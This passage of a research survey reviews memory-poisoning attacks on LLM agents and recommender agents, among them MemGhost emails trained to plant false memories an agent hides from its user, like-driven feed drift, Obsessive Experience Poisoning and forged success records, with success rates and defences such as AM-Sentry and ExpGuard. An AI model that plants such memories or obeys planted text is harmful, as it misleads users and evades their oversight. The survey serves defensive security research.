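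Bu and colleagues also tested an older method, blunt advertising that praises the attacker's tool extravagantly and disparages its rivals. It succeeded almost every time on GPT-5.6-Terra and 96% of the time on GPT-5.6-Luna, beating the Role Grounding Attack on both. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash it succeeded only 28% of the time. The false preference worked more consistently across models, but a seller who knew that the victim's agent ran on one of the OpenAI models would have done better with the advertising.

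The simulated platform already recorded who wrote each post, so Bu and colleagues tried adding a reminder before every memory update. It named the publisher and explained that "user" in a quotation refers to someone in the publisher's own conversations. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack's average success rate fell from 94% to 32%. The attack rarely worked on the memory systems A-MEM (6%) and LangMem (12%), but it still succeeded more than half the time on Mem0 and MemOS. How well such labels work also depends on the channel. *CAPTURE* (2026) notes that a check based only on a text's source does well on untrusted channels, but not where user and attacker write the same kind of sentence.

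None of the agents in these experiments was a recommender, and choosing among ten tools is a simpler task than ranking items against a detailed profile.

### An email that leaves a false memory

Personal agents also read content without being asked. OpenClaw, a widely copied design, runs scheduled checks called heartbeats, for instance to look for urgent emails. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that these checks can share a session with the user's conversations. A social post that the agent reads during a check can then enter its long-term memory without the user seeing the post.

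Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, developed an attack called MemGhost for agents of this type in July. The attacker sends one email to the victim and gets no feedback. They don't know which model the agent uses, what its memory contains or when it will read the message. The attack has to meet three conditions, and the end-to-end success rate counts only the cases that meet all of them:

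$$\text{E2E} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{\text{saved}}^{(i)} \cdot I_{\text{hidden}}^{(i)} \cdot I_{\text{used}}^{(i)}$$

$I_{\text{saved}}$ is 1 if the agent writes the false memory into lasting storage. $I_{\text{hidden}}$ is 1 if the agent's visible reply gives no sign of the attempt, and $I_{\text{used}}$ is 1 if the false memory affects the agent's answer in a later session. Each is 0 otherwise.

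Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write the emails. It practised on a shadow agent, a simplified imitation of a personal agent with its own inbox and memory files. After each attempt, another language model judged the changes to those files and the reply that a user would have seen. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{inj}} \cdot (R_{\text{stl}} + \lambda)$$

where $R_{\text{inj}}$ rates the saved memory and $R_{\text{stl}}$ rates how well the reply conceals it. If the agent saves nothing, $R_{\text{inj}}$ is zero and so is the whole reward. The small constant $\lambda$ gives the email writer some credit for getting a memory saved before it has learned to keep the agent quiet about it.

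The reward also depends on where the agent saves the text. A memory earns the full reward if it is in a file that the agent loads every session, but only a fifth if the agent must search for it, because the agent may never retrieve it. The writer was trained first on successful emails and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high reward. After training, it could write an email for a new false memory in a single attempt.

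The test cases contained false facts and false preferences that posed risks ranging from financial loss to harm to health and safety. In each case, the attacker's email arrived among ordinary messages on a real mail server. The agent checked the inbox on a schedule in background runs and at the user's request in foreground runs. Later, in a fresh session, the user asked a question that the false memory was relevant to. The table gives results for the 56 cases that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training.

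| Model behind the agent | Background: end to end | Foreground: saved | Foreground: hidden | Foreground: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |

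Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that often failed to save the false memory. MiniMax-M2.5 saved it almost every time but usually revealed the attack when a user was present, because it tends to include its working notes in its replies. Zhang and colleagues observe that this flaw accidentally protects the user, and that agents that show less of their work may be easier to attack without detection.

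Handwritten emails that simply asked the agent to save something and keep quiet about it never succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Grok 4.1 Fast, the plainest such email worked in 79% of background runs, so attacks on some agents would hardly need a trained attacker.

Zhang and colleagues chose their cases in a way that raises the success rates. They wrote 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed the agent's later answer. They then divided these between training and testing. False memories that GPT-5.4 would have ignored therefore had little chance of entering the test, which favours the attack most on that model. The results show how often an email can plant a memory already known to work, but not how often planted memories in general change the agent's answers.

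The emails also worked on agents that differed from the shadow agent. With GPT-5.4 in background runs, end-to-end success was 80% on NanoClaw and 82% on Hermes, two other personal agents. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory files of OpenClaw and Hermes with Mem0, which retrieves memories by comparing embeddings, end-to-end success was 86% on both. DataSentinel, a detector that inspects incoming text for injected instructions, missed 92% of the emails.

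Having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done was far more effective. When Zhang and colleagues added this request to the foreground test, end-to-end success fell from 75% to 2% (1 of 56 cases) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 52% to 4% on Hermes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 still concealed the attack more often, with end-to-end success rates of 20% and 23%.

Asking the question reveals the false memory but doesn't prevent it. The OpenClaw agent still saved the text in 68% of cases. The user would have to read the report carefully and delete the entry, and no one is there to ask during a scheduled check.

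### A feed that learns from the wrong likes

The attacks on assistants and personal agents put a false sentence into memory. In *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, September 2026), the corrupted record is a list of posts that the user has liked, and every like on it is real. In the paper's scenario, a person lets a language-model agent run their social-media account. The agent reads the feed and likes posts on the person's behalf, and the platform uses those likes to decide what to show next.

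They adapted the platform's recommender from OASIS, a simulator of social networks. It turns the user's biography and every post into embeddings. In slightly simplified notation, the score of post $p$ for user $u$ is

$$S(p) = \cos(u, p)\left(1 + \frac{w}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{L}} \cos(p, q)\right)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, $\mathcal{L}$ holds the five most recently liked posts, and $w$ sets how much those likes count. The standard value of $w$ is 1. The system takes the 100 posts with the highest scores and shows the agent ten of them at random.

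The bracketed term creates a feedback loop. When the agent likes a post, similar posts score higher, so more of them appear in the feed and get liked too. A post almost identical to everything in $\mathcal{L}$ scores nearly twice as high as it would with no like history.

The attacker uses this loop to gradually lead the feed away from the user's interests. They read the user's biography and find the ordinary posts that match it best. A language model then writes a chain of new posts from each of these in five stages. The first stage stays close to the biography, and each later stage moves a little further from it while staying close to the stage before.

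The attacker publishes everything at once and doesn't adjust it afterwards. The recommender shows the first-stage posts because they match the biography. Likes on those posts make it rank the second-stage posts higher, and likes at each later stage do the same for the next.

The posts also have to attract likes, so each draft includes one feature that earlier research found to sway language models: a sharper opening, a little more detail, a sign of popularity, a hint of expertise or a tidier style. A program then adds or dilutes words from the user's profile until the draft is as similar to the profile as intended. In the main test, GPT-5.4-nano wrote 40 posts for each stage, or 200 per victim.

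#### How far the chain can go

Xing and colleagues derived a limit on how far a chain of posts can drift from the biography. Beyond that limit, a post will lose its place to ordinary posts, however many similar posts the agent has liked.

Let $s$ be the similarity to the biography that a clean post needs to enter the feed, which here is the similarity of the hundredth-closest clean post. Let $\sigma$ be the similarity of the attacker's final-stage posts to the biography. If the agent's recent likes are all final-stage posts, another such post scores about $\sigma(1 + 1) = 2\sigma$, because these posts are nearly identical to each other.

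The clean post at the cut-off benefits less from the likes. If clean posts are scattered evenly around the user's embedding, its similarity to the liked posts is about $s\sigma$, which gives it a score of $s(1 + s\sigma)$. The final stage keeps its place if

$$2\sigma \ge s(1 + s\sigma)$$

Collecting the terms in $\sigma$ gives $\sigma(2 - s^2) \ge s$, so the lowest workable similarity is

$$\sigma_{\min} = \frac{s}{2 - s^2}$$

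With $s = 0.8$, the cut-off is $0.8 / 1.36$, or about 0.59. Xing and colleagues give an example with this cut-off in which the five stages have similarities of 0.87, 0.8225, 0.775, 0.7275 and 0.68. The final stage is feasible because its similarity is above the cut-off. With no like history, its posts would score 0.68 and lose to the clean post, which would score 0.8. Once the likes come from the final stage, its posts score 1.36 and beat the clean post, which scores about 1.24.

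The theory also explains the intermediate stages. If the agent's likes come from stage $n$, a post from the next stage enters the feed only when

$$\cos(p_n, p_{n+1}) \ge \frac{s(1 + s\sigma_n)}{\sigma_{n+1}} - 1$$

For the four steps in the example, the required similarity between neighbouring stages is about 0.65, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.86. A direct jump from 0.87 to 0.68 would require two posts with a similarity of 0.995, which is geometrically impossible because posts at those two distances from the biography can have a similarity of at most 0.953.

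The chain was less essential in practice. When Xing and colleagues published only a final stage, its posts reached 40 of 50 users, and with more stages they eventually reached all 50. The poisoned posts began as rewrites of ordinary ones, so likes for the ordinary posts were often enough to promote the poisoned versions.

The limit also becomes stricter as the platform grows. The experiments used about 2,000 clean posts, so the 100 closest were the top 5%. On a platform with millions of posts, the hundredth-closest post could match the biography almost perfectly. With a cut-off of $s = 0.95$, the limit is about 0.87, so the final stage could fall only 0.08 below the cut-off, compared with 0.21 when $s = 0.8$. An attacker on a large platform would probably have much less room to lead the feed away from the user's interests.

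#### Results by model

Xing and colleagues ran the attack on 50 user profiles for 400 browsing rounds each. The table gives averages per user. The second column is the first round in which final-stage posts filled at least half of the ten-post feed. The third is the number of poisoned posts that became candidates even though their similarity to the biography was below the cut-off, and the last is the number of those that the agent liked.

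| Victim model | Final stage first fills half the feed | Entered despite low similarity (of 200) | Liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Round 209 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Round 222 | 68.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Round 234 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Round 188 | 47.7 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Round 247 | 54.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Round 179 | 57.3 | 44.2 |

The stages appeared roughly in the intended order. With GPT-5.4-nano, the agent liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, while posts from the final stage appeared mainly after round 100. On four other collections of posts, tested with ten users and two victim models, posts from the final stage first made up half the feed between rounds 146 and 262.

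This happened even with agents that didn't prefer the attacker's posts. GPT-5.4-mini did prefer them, liking 12% to 18%, depending on the feature added, compared with 6% of clean posts. DeepSeek v4 Pro liked both kinds at about the same rate, around 12%, and GPT-5.4-nano liked most of the attacker's versions slightly less often than clean posts. With both of these models, the loop still brought the final stage into the feed.

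The final-stage posts filled half the feed only at their peak. There were 40 of them, so even if all were among the 100 candidates, they would take up four of the ten places on average.

The test may also exaggerate the role of the feedback loop because the system removed each post from the pool once the agent had liked it. If the like rates refer to posts shown, an agent that likes one in ten would remove about 400 posts over 400 rounds, many of them close matches to the biography. The cut-off would then fall, and less similar posts could enter even without the feedback loop.

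Changes to the scoring formula provide better evidence for the loop. When Xing and colleagues raised the weight $w$, posts from the last three stages took over the feed sooner. Limiting the like history to one or five posts also made stages arrive sooner. Histories of ten or twenty posts delayed them a little, because they kept old likes that favoured the earlier stages.

In the main test, the model was instructed to keep each post's original topic and claims, so the final-stage posts were less personal versions of posts that already suited the user. The attacker gained space in the feed that could later carry an advertisement, but the test doesn't show that a seller could use the chain to promote a product. The attacker also had to write 200 posts for one victim, about a tenth of the number of clean posts on the whole simulated platform.

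#### Giving the reader a memory

In the main test, the victim agent had no memory of its own. It judged each feed afresh from the user's profile, and the only record that changed was the platform's list of likes. Xing and colleagues also tested an OpenClaw agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which carried no memory between rounds because they restarted its session each time. Poisoned posts again took up a large part of the feed.

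In a separate test with GPT-5.4-nano, they listed the agent's most recent likes in its prompt. The list held one, two, five or ten posts, and the agent used it in one of three modes:

- In neutral mode, the agent saw the list with no advice on how to use it.
- In the mode favouring similar posts, the prompt told the agent that it tends to like posts resembling those on the list.
- In the mode seeking novelty, the prompt told the agent that it tends to avoid such posts.

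Xing and colleagues found that telling the agent to favour similar posts helped the attacker, as the poisoned stages took over the feed sooner. This instruction adds a second feedback loop to the platform's own, because an early like then affects both what the agent sees and what it chooses. Telling the agent to seek novelty delayed the stages and sharply reduced the number of poisoned posts that entered the feed and received likes. The instruction mattered more than the number of posts on the list.

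## Poisoning what an agent concludes from its own experience

An attacker can corrupt an agent's lessons by supplying experiences from which the agent itself draws and saves the wrong conclusion. The Like Trap worked similarly, in that every like was real and the attacker only influenced what the agent saw beforehand. This kind of attack needs reflection to run as designed, whereas DrunkAgent has to stop reflection from changing an item's memory. The direct tests all use agents other than recommenders, such as ones that solve maths problems or answer medical questions.

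### From narrow cases to a broad rule

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, introduced Obsessive Experience Poisoning in May. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot see or edit the agent's memory. From time to time the agent reflects on its conversation history and saves general rules in a shared memory that later sessions read. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker finds a method that solves an unusual task but fails on most ordinary ones.
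2. They add an account of the disaster that would follow if the agent used the standard method instead.
3. They submit several such cases in conversation and wait for the agent to reflect on them.

Let $t_e$ be the unusual task, $s_e$ its solution and $m_e$ the method behind it. The first step sets two conditions:

$$\mathcal{O}(t_e, s_e) = \text{True} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}[S(t, m_e)] < \epsilon$$

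On the left, an objective check $\mathcal{O}$ accepts the solution. On the right, the method's success rate on ordinary tasks $\mathcal{D}$ is below a small threshold $\epsilon$, where $S$ is 1 if the method solves task $t$ and 0 otherwise. A filter that examines only the case finds no error, because the harm comes from using the method on other tasks.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a holiday in Miami, the agent books it without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the user. In another, a blizzard traps a skier. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before booking any travel. When a later user needs a flight to an indoor business meeting in Chicago, the agent looks up the weather first, an extra step that doesn't affect the booking.

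The medical version does more damage. After reading cases in which someone missed the more dangerous diagnosis, the agent adopts a rule to prefer the diagnosis with the worst consequences. It then diagnoses dengue in a patient who has chikungunya.

The disaster matters because a single case can support many different lessons. Wang and colleagues describe the choice between candidate rules with a score:

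$$\text{Score}(r) = A(r) + \lambda R(r) + \eta T(r) - \gamma\,\Omega(r), \qquad P(r) \propto e^{\beta\,\text{Score}(r)}$$

Here $A$ is how well the recent cases support rule $r$, $R$ is how much danger the rule seems to avoid, $T$ is the extra trust the agent gives its own reflections, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated rules. The other symbols set how much each part counts. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a narrow rule and a broad rule start with equal scores, so each has a 50% chance. If the threatened disaster adds 3 to the broad rule's score, that rule becomes about 20 times as likely as the narrow one, which raises its chance to 95%. These numbers are invented, and Wang and colleagues use the formula to explain the attack without measuring its terms.

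### Results in maths, medicine and tool use

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tasks that require calling outside tools. They injected ten cases in each domain. Language models drafted and reviewed the cases under human supervision.

Only two of the ten show the unusual method succeeding. The other eight are cautionary examples in which a standard method goes wrong, and both medical cases in the paper give a wrong answer and then correct it. Describing the attack as a set of correct solutions therefore fits its theory better than it fits most of the test material.

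The table compares agents that learned from ordinary experience with agents that learned from the attacker's cases.

| Agent and model | Maths accuracy | Medical accuracy | Steps per tool task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 91.4% → 40.3% | 87.1% → 42.9% | 1.18 → 2.87 |
| LangChain agent, GPT-4o | 92.9% → 38.6% | 85.7% → 44.9% | 1.16 → 2.83 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 98.9% → 28.6% | 93.1% → 69.4% | 1.31 → 3.08 |

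In maths and medicine, the attack success rate is the share of questions that the agent gets wrong only because of the attack. For tool use, it is the share of tasks that take extra steps. With GPT-4o, the rates were 59.1% in maths, 52.0% in medicine and 71.9% in tool use. Rates were similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max, somewhat lower for DeepSeek-V3.2, and only about 30% in each domain for GPT-4o mini.

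Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they reflect better and follow their own rules more faithfully. The results for the two GPT-4o models fit this explanation. On maths, the larger model wrote a harmful broad rule 77% of the time and the smaller one 56%. The GPT-5.4 results are harder to interpret because that model ran in a different agent. Its maths accuracy fell by 70 percentage points, but its medical accuracy fell by only 24, about half of GPT-4o's drop.

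### What makes the attack work

The threatened disaster contributes most to the attack's success. When the cases contained only the problem, the attack succeeded 5% to 9% of the time. Adding the solution raised this to 10% to 18%, and adding the disaster raised it to 52% to 72%. Correctness helps the cases pass a filter but does little to persuade the agent.

The attack depends less on reflection than its name suggests. In another test, the agent read the attacker's cases directly without summarising them into a rule, and the attack still succeeded 47% of the time in maths, 34% in medicine and 65% in tool use.

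The wording of the reflection prompt also helped the attacker. It described the model as a safety analyst and the cases as incident records, and the model's task was to state the most important principle for avoiding similar failures. The model didn't have to state when the principle applies, and requiring that might produce narrower rules.

The attacker's share of the experiences under review makes a large difference too. If that share is $\alpha$, the method's apparent success rate is

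$$\hat{J}(m_e) = \alpha\,\hat{J}_{\text{edge}}(m_e) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{J}_{\text{ordinary}}(m_e)$$

where the two terms on the right are its success rates on the attacker's cases and on ordinary ones. Suppose the method always works on the attacker's cases and works on 5% of ordinary ones. It looks perfect if the agent sees only the attacker's cases, but has an apparent success rate of 24% if they make up a fifth of the total. Wang and colleagues found that the attack had little effect at low shares and was strongest when the attacker's cases filled the whole review. An agent that reflects after every session gives an attacker that condition for free, while one that reviews many users' sessions together would dilute the attack.

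In tool use, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time after the agent had saved the rule and handled 50 further harmless queries. Two defences helped by challenging the rule before the agent saved it. Searching for a wider range of test cases cut the attack's success rate in maths from 59% to 37%, and having several agents debate the rule cut it to 29%.

### Over-generalisation on newer models

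*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related failure in October on six models released this year. The part of the benchmark called Scope Poisoning uses only authentic records. It changes only the contexts that the records come from, so that a policy that is right in one setting seems to apply in others. The design doesn't depend on a threatened disaster.

The results include only questions that the agent answered properly both with no memory and with a clean one. On multiple-choice questions, the poisoned memory changed the answer in 46.9% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5, 62.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna and 71.3% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The other three models fell within that range. When the agents answered in their own words, the range was 51.7% to 75.3%.

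The agents learned a sound lesson from the records but also applied it outside the setting the records described, where almost all the errors occurred. DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved correctly on 99.4% of questions within that setting and 26.7% of those outside it. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 100% and 52%, respectively.

Leaving out true experiences can have the same effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved correctly 96% of the time when it kept a whole pool of genuine records, but only 29% of the time when it kept a biased selection from that pool. Pan and colleagues tried five defences against Scope Poisoning on that model, and the best reduced the attack's success rate only from 70.4% to 63.8%.

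Pan and colleagues controlled the whole history, so their rates show how readily the models over-generalise but are weak evidence of how easily an outsider could cause this. The rates also show that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4o. It can also affect agents that learn to defend themselves. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that observes a genuine attack and writes a policy that keeps blocking such attacks but causes a lasting loss of service.

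### Forged records of success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, December 2025) gave an agent false examples to copy instead of changing its rules. The attack targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The agent keeps an experience memory of tasks it has completed successfully.

The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes but contains code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store of 110 records. A hundred describe sensible work. The other ten describe unsafe shortcuts, such as marking a data check as passed without running it, but are labeled as validated and safe. Each imitates the wording of a common request.

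The agent searches the store in two ways, by shared words and by the similarity of embeddings, and takes the top three records from each search. A forged record therefore needs to do well in only one of them. Srivastava and He sent 12 ordinary requests and counted the poisoned records $p_i$ among all the records $t_i$ that each one retrieved:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i t_i} = \frac{23}{48} \approx 0.479$$

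Poisoned records made up 9% of the store but 48% of what the agent retrieved. Srivastava and He write that the agent then adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they report figures only for retrieval, not for the agent's later behavior. The attacker also wrote the hundred sensible records, so the experiment did not test forged records alongside a history that the agent had built up itself. The method needs an agent that runs code it finds in documents, which a recommender has no reason to do. In a shop, an attacker would have to plant forged examples another way, for instance through queries, as in MINJA.

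Later studies measured how agents behaved. In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) adapted the attack in November to three sets of agent tasks and recorded how often the attacker achieved the intended result. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 49.7% of runs on STATE-Bench, which simulates office procedures; 56.8% on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps; and 67.9% on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on earlier sessions. The agents ran on Gemma 4 12B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, but Chen and colleagues don't say which of these models produced the three rates.

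PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, only lowered the rates to 37–57%. ExpGuard, which estimates how a retrieved record would affect the current task and rewrites the record if it seems risky, lowered them to 9–17%.

### Corrupted rules and corrupted examples

OEP corrupts the rules an agent draws from its experience, while MemoryGraft corrupts the examples the agent imitates. A rule can affect a whole field of tasks, whereas a forged example influences only requests similar enough to retrieve it. The rule also omits the details that would show how narrow the experience behind it was.

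The two attacks also call for different checks. Srivastava and He propose that an agent sign its record of each task it completes and ignore any record without a valid signature. This would exclude forged records that arrive in a document, but it would not stop OEP, in which the agent writes the harmful rule itself and would sign it.

Wang and colleagues used the maths problems to compare OEP with four other attacks, using GPT-4o and the same kind of memory for all five. The table gives the attack success rates.

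| Attack | No defence | Prompt filter | Model auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 97.7% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| MINJA | 68.9% | 65.4% | 14.9% |
| OEP | 59.1% | 58.6% | 40.3% |
| MemoryGraft | 52.6% | 50.6% | 5.4% |
| AgentPoison | 46.3% | 48.9% | 5.7% |

The auditor is a language model that inspects both the user's messages and the stored memories. Its instructions mention narrow rules presented as general principles, yet OEP succeeded in 40% of cases. With no defence, OEP was weaker than MINJA and much weaker than direct injection, so a seller would have reason to prefer it only where a shop inspects its agents' memories.

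### A hypothetical case in a shop

Suppose, as an invented example, that the CD shop also sells portable record players, and that its recommender keeps one set of lessons for all customers. A rival who sells full-size turntables buys four players from one brand and returns them. Each refund takes six weeks, and the rival reports the delay accurately. One report adds that a customer who had bought the player as a wedding present would have had neither the gift nor the money to replace it.

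The agent reflects on the four reports and saves a lesson that portable players are risky to recommend to anyone who might need a refund. The lesson doesn't mention a brand, even though other brands refund within days, so the agent now ranks every portable player lower and the rival's turntables move up. A moderator who compared the four reports with the shop's records would find nothing false in them.

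Wang and colleagues break the chance of harm into stages, which apply here as well:

$$P(\text{harm}) \approx P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{applied}) \times P(\text{wrong here})$$

With invented values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the lesson would spoil about 30% of the rankings in which a portable player belongs near the top. If the shop stored the brand with each lesson and retrieved it only for that brand, the second factor would fall almost to zero for every other brand.

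Acting on the lesson could also make it harder to correct. Once the shop stops recommending portable players, fewer customers buy them, so the agent sees fewer of the trouble-free refunds that would contradict the lesson.

The OEP attack appears much weaker without the imagined wedding, since cases without a disaster succeeded at most 18% of the time. The MemForm results are more concerning, because authentic records misled the agents about half the time or more.

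### Recommenders that could over-generalise

Several recommender designs, including AgentCF, could make this mistake in their reflection step. In *STARec* (2025), an agent rewrites a customer's memory when its prediction is wrong, and i²Agent revises a profile after feedback. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) lists AgentCF and CRAVE among systems that summarise rules about preferences.

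In most of these designs, the damage would stay local. *SAGER* (2026) points out that what AgentCF and i²Agent learn stays with the agents involved in the interaction. One bad jazz record might lead a customer's agent to avoid jazz, but it would not create a rule for the whole shop. AgentCF's customers also don't type anything, so an attacker could describe a disaster only in an item's listing. The description could then reach the memories of customers who buy the item or see it as a decoy.

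*Seeing and Reflecting* (2026) criticises existing recommender agents for updating their memory coarsely, with no explicit limits on which attributes to reinforce or correct. Its own design, MMEACR, compares items to extract the attributes that matter to the customer and uses them to guide the update. In the record-player case, this might help the agent blame the brand instead of the category, although MMEACR was designed to improve accuracy rather than to defend against poisoning.

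Shared lessons would be more dangerous. In October, *Federated Recommender Agents* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposed FedRecAgent, in which each customer's device turns recent choices into a general explanation and uploads it. A server merges the explanations into a bank that other customers' agents consult. Each upload describes the situation before a choice, the direction the choice took, and a reason for it.

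To protect privacy, the prompts tell the device to leave out specific items and personal details, which would also show how narrow a lesson is. A rule against one brand is unlikely to survive in that form, but a broader claim could, such as that customers abandon a category after a disappointment. There is some protection because the bank stores different choices made in the same situation separately, and each device revises shared explanations that its own customer's behaviour doesn't support.

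A lesson could spread even further through an agent that tunes the recommender itself. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes one that draws general patterns from past experiments on live users, such as that pushing variety too hard reduces engagement. To mislead it, an attacker would have to change the outcome of an experiment, which would probably take many accounts.

No published experiment has tried OEP or MemoryGraft on any of these recommenders. The nearest evidence comes from Hao and colleagues, who use the term "reflection laundering" for the way reflection can turn planted text into what looks like a genuine preference. When they followed their marker phrases through AgentCF, they also checked whether later reflections added new reasoning to the planted claim. Reflections did so for about 3% of affected customers in each of the first two rounds after the phrase reached them, 17% in the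 third and 6% in the fourth, when an average of only two customers remained to check. AgentCF usually repeated the phrases without adding new reasoning.

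## How model and memory design change the outcome

DrunkAgent tested its attack on recommender agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one check on GPT-4 Turbo, and VirusCascade used GPT-4o mini. All three models are old, so evidence on newer models has to come from studies of general-purpose agents.

Three studies from this year, none of which tested a recommender agent, follow poisoned text through each stage at which an attack can fail. The agent may never write the text to memory, rewrite it in a way that removes the attacker's message, fail to retrieve it later, or retrieve it and ignore it. In June, Dash and colleagues compared two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to five agents, each running on four models. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues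 ran five memory systems on four models through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks.

### Whether the agent saves the text

Systems that save something after every session nearly always store the poison. In MemoryDojo, four of the five memory systems stored it in at least 96% of runs on GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks came from one field, such as banking. Torres and colleagues report an average of 98% across their agents and models.

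OpenClaw and Hermes have more control over what they save, and their rates are lower. Dash and colleagues tested them with six kinds of text. In the table, "used later" is the share of saved entries that influenced the agent's response to a related request in a new session.

| What the text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
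| Takes effect when the user gives an ordinary "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary will keep it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Describes an invented past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Adds a step to a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The end-to-end success rate is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of text and averaging the results. Dash and colleagues trace the gap to three design choices. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that repeated text can easily reach. It also loads a copy of its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves old entries only if the agent searches for them.

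OpenClaw's resistance may not hold against a better attack. In 95% of foreground tests with GPT-5.4, MemGhost emails written by a trained model caused OpenClaw to save a false memory. The comparison is rough because the model and the test also differed.

AgentCF resembles Hermes more than OpenClaw because it saves and reads item memories automatically. Of the kinds of text in the table, a seller's description is most like the plausible false fact. That kind was the hardest to get into OpenClaw, but it succeeded about two-thirds of the time on Hermes.

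A shop could add a check before each write. Torres and colleagues built one, AM-Sentry, in which a language model scores every proposed memory. One of its three settings computes a vulnerability score

$$V = t\,(1 - o)$$

where $t$ is high for instructions and low for facts, and $o$ is how far the system trusts the source. It rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more. An order from an untrusted sender ($t = 1$, $o = 0.2$) scores 0.8 and fails. If the same sender politely introduces a new colleague who should receive copies of contracts, the judge may class the email as contact information ($t = 0.1$). It then scores 0.08 and passes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this setting let in 70% to 84% of politely worded attacks.

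The strictest setting, which uses seven checks and a second judge, let in 15% on average with the three stronger models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. The simpler formula would cause a further problem for a shop. It gives facts a $t$ of zero, so a product description written as a list of facts would score zero no matter who wrote it.

### What rewriting and merging remove

Mem0 was the exception in MemoryDojo, storing the poison in only 61% of runs, probably because it has a language model extract facts from each session and drops the rest. Torres and colleagues also found that only Mem0 and ExpeL, an agent that keeps records of past attempts as examples for new tasks, sometimes failed to store an attack. Both transform text before saving it.

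Graphiti filters out much of the poison later, because it stores whole sessions but answers searches with short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the poison word for word, but none of the facts it returned contained the instruction.

Strict memory formats can protect against attacks better than rewriting does. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected attacks on a memory of raw text, then tried them on other kinds of memory. The attacks kept 81% of their harm in running summaries and 71% in stored reflections, but less in profiles and graphs, which restrict what an entry can contain. In six control tests with the strictest formats, none of the edits they searched did any harm. A shop could similarly store each CD's memory as fixed fields for genre, format and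 year, but it would lose the descriptions of suitable listeners, which are much of the reason for having a language model write the memory.

DrunkAgent uses injected instructions to avoid rewriting, and this may be the part of the attack that has lost the most effectiveness over time. Torres and colleagues tried a standard injection text from AgentDojo, an older security benchmark, and it failed almost every time on three of the five agents, though it succeeded 92% of the time on ExpeL. In MemoryDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna followed the basic poison in 21% to 25% of the sessions where the poison first appeared.

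DrunkAgent's blocking instructions worked every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A current model would probably follow them less reliably, and whenever it failed to, reflection could rewrite the seller's text and remove most of the attack's effect.

Merging duplicate entries might also protect the agent. Torres and colleagues argue that simple deduplication would defeat Zombie Agents, an earlier attack that uses malicious web pages, because it needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. They don't test this, and the argument doesn't apply to their own attack or MemoryDojo's, which deliver the text once. Deduplication might weaken MINJA, which leaves many similar records behind.

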